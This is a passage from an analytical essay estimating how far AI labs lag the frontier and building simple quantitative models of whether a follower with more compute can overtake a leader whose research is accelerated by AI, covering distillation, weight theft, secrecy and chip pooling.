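| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept most of the mathematical skill but lost much of the performance in science. Results on a single benchmark can therefore make distillation look more powerful than it is. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab manage with several times less compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times less.

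The data needed is modest. R1's 800,000 examples totaled about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). If MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude averaged 10,000 tokens each, it may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. A lab can use it to approach the leader, but needs better algorithms of its own or more compute to get ahead. A follower with more compute could therefore use distillation to catch up quickly and then try to overtake the leader. It would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI doubts distillation can fully replace.

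Leaders can't easily stop distillation while they sell access to their models. Labs may be able to block direct attacks, but rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in 2026. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) suggests that this could encourage more limited releases.

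### Theft

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could be faster than any other route because the thief skips the training run. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors or governments might try it, but they give no example that could be used to estimate a delay. The best-known case is fictional. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 helps DeepCent get within two months of OpenBrain.

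A rival that stole only a model's weights wouldn't learn how the leader trained the model, so it would need the code or the researchers' notes to build the next one. It would also need chips to run the stolen model. If that model can do AI research, a rival with more chips than the leader could run more copies of it than the leader could.

### How far behind the followers are

Comparing released models gives a rough idea of how quickly all these routes work together. Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag on its capabilities index and has a separate estimate for Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results for cybersecurity and visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, and FutureSearch cites one by its American counterpart,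 CAISI. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests that use public questions with tests that use private ones.

| Models behind the frontier | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open, January–May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 (6 by a stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Open, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 | Semafor |
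| Open, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI evaluation | 8 | FutureSearch |
| Open | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

The four-month estimate is among the lowest partly because of how Epoch AI defines catching up. It counts an open model as level with an earlier leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, counts as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 five months earlier, because their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises to six months.

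Public benchmarks also make open models look better than they are, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for those tests. scaling01 reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish for its Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. The private tests suggest a longer lag, and six to eight months seems to fit the evidence better than four.

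Even a seven-month lag is short for labs with so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leaders typically have about ten times as much. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10x a year, a tenfold shortage would by itself leave a lab 12 months behind, while a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 3.8x in effective compute. On these rough figures, the followers get about 2.6 times as much from their compute as the leaders do, a difference that distillation or tuning for benchmarks could explain. The difference also suggests that missing algorithms are not the main thing holding these labs back.

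### What released models leave out

A lag between released models can understate the real one, because leaders may keep stronger models internal. Suppose the leader releases its models h_L months after finishing them, and the follower waits h_F months. Then

real lag = public lag + h_L − h_F

If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits four months to release its model while the follower waits one, the real lag is seven months. These waiting times are invented, since labs rarely disclose them. The difference between the public and real lag matters for research as well as measurement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own work before any rival can distil it. Much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic appeared only in unreleased models, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful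 than their public ones.

The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, if progress speeds up. When effective compute grows 10x a year, a four-month lag is a 2.2x gap in effective compute. If the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, as METR's main estimate suggests for Anthropic, the same lag would be a 4.3x gap. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-model lag rose only slightly, from three months for 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, but the frontier may now advance further each month.

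### The access effect and the performance effect

Diffusion helps followers catch up, but the same discoveries also move the frontier. Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a lab spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects:

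- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the actors with the largest budgets can reach new capabilities first.

For example, suppose a capability requires 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's software, and software efficiency triples each year at every lab. The table shows effective compute, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, for two labs whose training compute stays fixed.

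| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lab | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Smaller lab | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The larger lab reaches the capability after one year and the smaller one after two. By then the larger lab is at 27, still three times ahead, so diffusion has not reduced its lead.

In this basic model, the lab with the most compute always leads. But a lab with less compute can lead if it has algorithms that others lack. Pilz and colleagues allow for this, but they expect the largest investors to have the best secret algorithms too, because those investors can hire the best researchers. If the leader does have less compute than a follower, the performance effect works against it, because as the leader's algorithms spread, the follower can use them in larger training runs. The follower would gain even more from an algorithm whose benefit grows with scale.

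How large a compute edge the follower needs depends on the delay. If it uses the same algorithms as the leader but d months late, and software improves by a factor of S a year, it draws level when

K = S^(d/12)

If software improves 3x a year, making up for a four-month delay requires a K of 1.4, and a seven-month delay requires 1.9. At 10x a year, the same delays require 2.2 and 3.8. Google's edge of about 1.3 over Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have made up for a delay of about three months at 3x a year. This assumes that both labs devote the same share of their compute to training and that the leader's pace is steady.

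The access effect matters less to a follower that can already afford to train at the leader's scale. But it creates more competitors behind that follower, which could cut into the revenue that pays for its chips.

Near a performance ceiling, where a model is already about as good at a task as it can usefully be, the performance effect weakens but the access effect does not. Extra compute then helps the richest labs little, and poorer ones catch up. A compute edge should therefore matter most on tasks where models still have a lot of room to improve.

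### Reinvested savings

In Amodei's 2025 essay, a discovery that is a 2x "compute multiplier" lets a lab reach a given score with $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei argues that labs respond to such gains by spending at least as much as before and training a smarter model, because greater intelligence is worth so much, and that the common expectation of lower spending is mistaken. He says that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x and very occasionally of 10x.

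Amodei's test case was DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older and cost much less to train. But he thought training costs were already falling about 4x a year, and he considered V3 about 2x worse than the American models on the scaling curve. Together, these estimates meant that a training cost about 8x lower than that of American models from a year earlier would be in line with the trend. He expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations and apply them to training runs costing billions of dollars.

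So a follower can't count on a leader to pause and keep its savings while others catch up. But a follower with more compute also benefits from reinvestment, because it can apply the same multiplier to a larger training run. Amodei runs Anthropic and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so he had an interest in concluding that chips matter more than better algorithms. The argument has since become awkward for Anthropic, which has led with somewhat less compute than OpenAI and would lose part of its advantage if rivals gained the same multipliers.

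### Can automated research stay secret?

Anthropic acts as if its discoveries could spread to rivals. It removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, and METR says some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. Anthropic also credited Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability to human research but withheld the details as "research-sensitive", in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A lab gains little by hiding a method that rivals already have or could never copy, so Anthropic presumably thought its methods were new and usable elsewhere. Ordinary commercial caution could also explain some of the secrecy.

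Automating research could make algorithmic secrets easier to keep. If these secrets now spread mainly through employees who change jobs, a lab could slow the spread by having AI systems do most of the research, so that fewer people understand each discovery. A lab can also keep its best models internal, which prevents rivals from distilling them or seeing evidence that a new method works. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a lab with less revenue can buy fewer chips.

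But rivals can automate research too. If AI doubles the speed of research at both labs, the follower needs three months instead of six to rediscover something the leader has found. The leader makes twice as much progress in each of those months, so its lead in software efficiency doesn't shrink. The lead shrinks only if AI speeds up rediscovery more than it speeds up the leader's new research. That is plausible, because a follower that knows a solution exists can concentrate its AI systems on finding it.

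The agents' low scores on Epoch AI's InnovationEval suggest that AI is still poor at rediscovery without hints. It does much better with a detailed clue. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This is only a loose analogy for working out a leader's algorithms from its finished model, because a security fix points directly to the flaw it repairs, while a finished model reveals much less about its training.

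For now, automation probably helps a leader keep secrets, as long as the leader also holds back its best models. That advantage should weaken as rivals' AI gets better at research. Secrets would be hardest to keep from a rival with a lot of compute, because it could test many more guesses about what the leader had found.

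## Whether a follower with more compute could offset faster research

A follower with more compute can usually offset a leader's much faster research for only a few months. To offset it for longer, the follower needs AI nearly as good as the leader's or a quick way to copy the leader's discoveries. A simple two-lab model with round numbers illustrates why, though it is not a forecast for any real lab.

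### Extra training compute alone

Suppose the leader, L, and the follower, F, start with equally efficient software, and F has K times L's compute. Compute grows at the same rate at both labs, so K stays constant. Without AI assistance, software efficiency at each lab would triple every year. L's progress multiplier is m_L and F's is m_F, and neither depends on compute, as in AI 2027. After t years, F's effective compute relative to L's is

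E_F / E_L = K × e^(−(m_L − m_F) × a × t), where a = ln 3

F is ahead at first because of its larger training runs. It loses its advantage when the ratio falls to 1, which happens after

t = ln K / ((m_L − m_F) × a) years

If L has a multiplier of 5, AI 2027's figure for a superhuman coder, and F has a multiplier of 1, meaning no AI assistance, then a compute edge of K = 2 lasts F 1.9 months and K = 10 lasts 6.3 months. Because this time grows with the logarithm of K, each further doubling of F's compute adds only 1.9 months. If software normally improved 10x a year instead of 3x, these times would be about half as long.

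Assuming that F and L start with equal software favors F. If L's software is already 1.5x as efficient, twice the compute gives F only 1.33x as much effective compute as L, and that advantage lasts about three weeks.

### Extra experiments

F's additional chips can also run more experiments. Under the formula from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, K times the experiment compute makes F's research K^0.45 times as fast, so K^0.45 replaces m_F. The table shows how many months F's advantage lasts with and without this effect. It includes a leader with a multiplier of 2.5, the middle of Cotra's range for the speedup in Anthropic's software progress.

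| F's compute edge (K) | L at 2.5, training only | L at 2.5, with experiments | L at 5, training only | L at 5, with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 40 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 17 | No limit | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 27 | No limit | 10 | No limit |

Extra experiments barely help F if it has twice L's compute, but if it has ten times as much and L's research multiplier is 5, they nearly double how long F's advantage lasts. With enough compute, F's research is as fast as L's and its advantage never runs out. This takes about 8 times L's compute if the multiplier is 2.5 and 36 times if it is 5.

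The same formula gives the experiment compute F would need to match a leader whose researchers have a labour acceleration of 4x. F's researchers have no AI assistance, so F needs K times the leader's experiment compute, where K^0.45 = 4^0.55, which makes K about 5.4. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, K is 1.8 if compute matters more (0.3 for labour, 0.7 for compute) and 25 if labour matters more (0.7 for labour, 0.3 for compute). Among the five largest American labs at the end of 2025, the widest gap in total compute was about 2.7x, between OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Of these three cases, an experiment compute advantage of that size would be enough only in the one where compute matters more.

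The elasticity of substitution, which measures how well labour and compute can replace each other, matters even more when the leader's speedup is large. The next table varies only this elasticity and keeps the weights at 0.55 and 0.45.

| Elasticity | Experiment compute to match 4x labour | Experiment compute to match 30x labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 7.3x | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 5.8x | 100x |
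| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 5.4x | 64x |
| 2.58 | 4.9x | 40x |

At an elasticity of 0.61, a human team can never do research more than about 2.5 times as fast, however many experiments it can run, because it runs out of people to design and interpret them. L passes that speed once its labour acceleration exceeds about 14x.

Poor substitution also limits L, which reaches a ceiling of 3.5x at the same elasticity. If the elasticity were close to zero, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, neither lab could gain much by adding only one input.

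### When discoveries get harder

The calculations so far leave out diminishing returns, which help F because L uses up the easy discoveries first. Suppose that doubling a lab's total research multiplies its software efficiency by 2^r. If L does research five times as fast as F for long enough, its total research approaches five times F's, and its software lead levels off at a factor of 5^r.

F can then stay level permanently with a much smaller compute edge. Its own research is K^0.45 times as fast as before, so it needs

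K = 5^(r / (1 + 0.45r))

The multiple needed is 3.5x with Davidson's estimate of 1.2 for r, and 10x with the value of about 4 implied by AI 2027's takeoff forecast. Both are far below the 36x needed if discoveries don't get harder.

This depends on L's multiplier staying at 5. A fixed compute edge can't keep up with a multiplier that rises as quickly as OpenBrain's does in AI 2027.

### Buying researchers with chips

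A follower with its own AI researchers is in a much better position, because it can use chips to run more of them. Tadepalli points out that a lab's quantity of AI labour depends on its inference efficiency, the amount of useful work its models do per unit of compute. If two labs have equally good and efficient AI, the one with twice the chips can run twice as many copies.

Twice as many researchers are worth less than researchers who work twice as fast, as Greenblatt stresses. Assume, then, that N times as many copies are worth N^0.6 times the labour. The 0.6 is an assumption, although it does reproduce the AI 2027 team's guess that 30 times as many researchers would triple the speed of research. F's research speed relative to L's is then

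(K^0.6)^0.55 × K^0.45 = K^0.78

With twice the compute, F now does research 1.7 times as fast as L. It would be 2 times as fast without the discount for parallel copies, and 1.4 times as fast if additional copies were useless.

With more compute, F could match L's pace using worse AI. If L's AI gives L a multiplier of 5, F with twice the compute would need AI that gives a multiplier of only 2.9 at L's level of compute.

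By this calculation, AI 2027 may underestimate the value of compute in the ending where the government pools American chips. With five times DeepCent's compute and similar AI, OpenBrain would do research 3.5 times as fast as DeepCent, but in the scenario it is only slightly faster.

Better software also lets a lab run more researchers on each chip. Forethought's simulation of a software explosion makes AI labour proportional to the level of software. If L's software is G times as efficient as F's, F can run K/G times as many AI researchers, and its relative research speed is

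(K / G)^0.33 × K^0.45

This stays above 1 until G reaches 5.1 if K = 2, or 1.9 if K = 1.3. F gains on L as long as G is below that limit, even if F's models are currently worse. Above the limit, L pulls away, and each gain in L's software makes it harder for F to catch up.

These calculations assume that F's AI can do the same kinds of research as L's, only less efficiently. If L's AI could choose good experiments and F's could not, running more copies of F's AI wouldn't make up for the difference.

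The AI Futures model suggests that this difference could be large. Lifland said on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because the lab would run short of experiment compute and good ideas. In the same model, an AI with 5 times better research taste gets 5 times the value from each unit of experiment compute. Under the K^0.78 rule, F would need about 8 times L's compute to match that by running more experiments and more copies.

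### A follower that automates later

A more realistic follower gets comparable AI some months after the leader. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes how such a follower might even benefit from waiting. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. The leader could guard against this by keeping its best models internal.

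Suppose L reaches a multiplier of 5 today and F gets equally good AI six months later. Until then, F's researchers have no AI assistance but can run more experiments than L. Afterwards, F can also run more AI researchers.

| F's compute edge (K) | L's lead in effective compute after six months | Further time until F draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9x | Never |
| 1.3 | 6.5x | 18 months |
| 2 | 3.7x | 4 months |
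| 5 | About level | None |

F recovers fairly quickly with twice L's compute, but with 1.3 times L's compute it takes so long that L would probably have much better AI by then. If L's multiplier had risen to 10 by the time F's reached 5, F would need about 2.4 times L's compute just to stop falling further behind.

In the first row, L's software stays 9x ahead once both labs have a multiplier of 5. That lead equals 4.8 months of progress at the new pace, compared with two years at the old one.

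### Copying after a delay

Now suppose that F copies each of L's discoveries d months later. The gap in months never changes, but it becomes a larger factor as L's research speeds up:

A_L / A_F = 3^(m_L × d / 12)

This is also the compute edge F needs to stay level in effective compute.

| L's multiplier | 2-month delay | 4-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.9x |
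| 2.5 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 5.0x |
| 5 | 2.5x | 6.2x | 25x |
| 10 | 6.2x | 39x | 610x |

F can offset a four-month copying delay with 1.4 times L's compute today, but would need 6.2 times L's compute at a multiplier of 5. Copying would still help F much more than unassisted research, which would require 36 times L's compute against the same leader. If AI shortened the delay in proportion to the multiplier, the compute ratio F needs would stay at 1.4.

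### Published models with several actors

The closest published model, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), covers how long one country can pause AI development before a rival catches up. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through copying, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, an exponent of 0.5, which is close to Greenblatt's 0.45.

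Copying slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. If the leader stops completely, the time until the follower catches up is roughly

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In Gan's main example the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that copies nothing but has as much research compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

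Gan also proves that a follower can't overtake a leader unless the follower's own research moves faster than the leader does, although copying can bring the follower close.

Gan's equations also apply when the follower has more compute and the leader does not slow down. With twice the leader's research compute and no copying, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in about 9 months. To catch up before the 18-month takeoff ends, it needs at least 1.35 times the leader's research compute.

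That result is much more favourable to the follower than the first steps of the two-lab model, mostly because Gan's follower starts out with AI about 87% as useful for research as the leader's. The follower is six months behind, but progress is still slow in the six months before the takeoff begins. Gan took the length of the takeoff, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, so Gan's model shows what follows from those guesses but doesn't test them.

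In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), whether AI progress becomes self-amplifying depends on a ratio, R, which is how much each improvement speeds up further research divided by how much harder further progress becomes. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the basic model, more compute makes progress faster but leaves R unchanged. A follower with more chips but an R below 1 could therefore still lose to a leader whose R stayed above 1 for long enough.

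The length of a development cycle also limits progress, because a lab's gains can't multiply by more than R in each cycle, however much compute it has. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the limit is 2.25x a year. A compute-rich follower with a slow cycle might gain more by shortening it than by adding chips.

Burtsev extends the model to several labs that learn from one another. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined R is 1.1, so progress becomes self-amplifying, though neither lab could achieve this alone. If only the follower copies, the combined R stays at 0.7. Copying in one direction helps the follower catch up but doesn't speed up the leader.

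Easy copying could also change how hard labs race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. A leader that expects rivals to copy it immediately may therefore invest less in research. The two-lab model leaves out this effect because it fixes L's multiplier.

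Some evidence suggests that labs improve fastest in the categories where they are furthest behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that, across 12 developers, a 10-point larger gap to the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in later releases. But this pattern applies to a lab's weak categories rather than its overall position, and it was strongest for weaker models. Random variation in scores could also explain some of it, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one.

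### Does extra compute keep its value?

The two-lab model measures who is ahead in effective compute, but the same lead may matter less as models improve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. They use a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

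Here C is effective training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the lowest error any model can reach. The paper compares a company whose spending on compute grows about 3.6x a year with a "meek" developer that always has $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year). The gap between their models' errors widens for a little over three years and then narrows, because both errors approach 1.7.

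Under the same formula, ten times the compute removes 30% of the avoidable error at any scale, and twice the compute removes 10%. The absolute reduction shrinks as models grow because less avoidable error remains. A tenfold compute advantage lowers the error by 0.26 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by only 0.03 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

This reduces the value of F's extra training compute and L's better software equally, because both act through effective compute. It changes how much users would notice the difference between the labs, but not which lab is ahead.

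The paper's evidence for convergence is mixed. Among models available at a fixed, low price, the best have moved closer to the best models overall. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the data were inconclusive, though the gap seemed constant or growing. They also say their argument may not hold for reinforcement learning, synthetic data, or competitive settings where a small advantage can decide who wins.

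*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that the conclusion depends on what people want from AI. Gaps between models eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, but can persist on measures without one, such as the length of task an AI can complete. An engineer who checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct will see less and less difference between models, but one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep seeing a difference.

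AI research looks more like the second case. By METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that the best AI can complete has grown about 7x a year, while effective compute has grown about 10x a year. If that relationship held, a lab with ten times its rival's effective compute could give its AI tasks about seven times as long. A small lead can also be enough when only the best model wins, as when a government gives a contract to a single company.

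Both papers mainly compare frontier developers with developers on fixed budgets and assume that everyone shares the same algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that catching up would take longer if leaders kept their discoveries secret. The convergence argument is therefore a better guide to whether small developers will eventually get today's capabilities than to which of two large labs will lead next year.

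### Buying and pooling chips

F's compute edge may also shrink because the leader can buy chips. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g_L each year and the follower's by g_F, the first formula becomes

t = ln K / ((m_L − m_F) × a + ln(g_L / g_F))

Suppose the leader has a research speed multiplier of 2.5, the follower has none, and the follower starts with twice the compute. If the leader's compute grows 4x a year and the follower's grows 3x, the follower's advantage from training compute lasts 4.3 months, compared with 5 months if both grew at the same rate. Steady buying makes little difference over such a short period, but if the leader rented enough chips to double its compute, the follower's advantage would disappear at once.

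A successful leader can often afford this, as Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's spending suggest. RAND modelled competing blocs of countries and found that returns from widespread use of AI can fund further investment, which adds to an early advantage. Rivals converge in some of the model's scenarios, while in others the gap becomes irreversible.

State backing could increase the leader's compute even faster. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. If the leader's share rose the same way, a foreign follower that started with twice the leader's compute and kept all its chips would end up with 0.8 times the leader's compute.

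Followers can pool their resources too. Suppose two followers have AI as good as the leader's, but each has 0.7 times as much compute. Under the K^0.78 rule, each does research at 76% of the leader's pace. If they merged, they would have 1.4 times the leader's compute and do research 1.3 times as fast. They could get a similar research gain by sharing discoveries without merging, provided they avoided repeating each other's experiments, but neither could train as large a model as the merged lab.

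A coalition could have a sizeable compute edge. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together had 1.4 times Anthropic's compute, although each alone had less than Anthropic. OpenAI's four largest American rivals together had 2.5 times its compute. A coalition could also seek compute outside these labs, since most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But much of it is already used for other products, so the coalition would have to outbid its current users.

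Governments outside the United States and China could also pool their computing capacity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that these "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but would need much more investment to keep up with the frontier. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A pooled project would still need to bring these researchers together and catch up on the leaders' unpublished methods, so enough chips for one large training run would not by itself make it competitive.

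### How many labs stay in contention

*AI 2027* placed OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* later put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months.

With a lead that short, a follower with more compute could overtake the leader. In the copying model, offsetting a two-month delay takes only 1.2 times the leader's compute if nobody's research has sped up, and 1.6 times if the leader has a multiplier of 2.5. Differences of that size already exist between large labs. At a multiplier of 5, the follower needs 2.5 times the leader's compute, which would be hard for a single follower to reach without a merger or a very large purchase.

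*Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that an explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also involved chip design and manufacturing would spread it across many. The two-lab model is consistent with this only if one lab automates its research well before the others. If several labs do so within a month or two of each other, the one with the most chips could overtake the rest.

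Lifland told AXRP that a close race would probably narrow the gap between labs' internal and public models. Followers could then learn from the leader's best work sooner. But he thinks a government could still settle a close race by choosing a favourite, because the chosen company could probably crush competitors whose AI was nearly as good.
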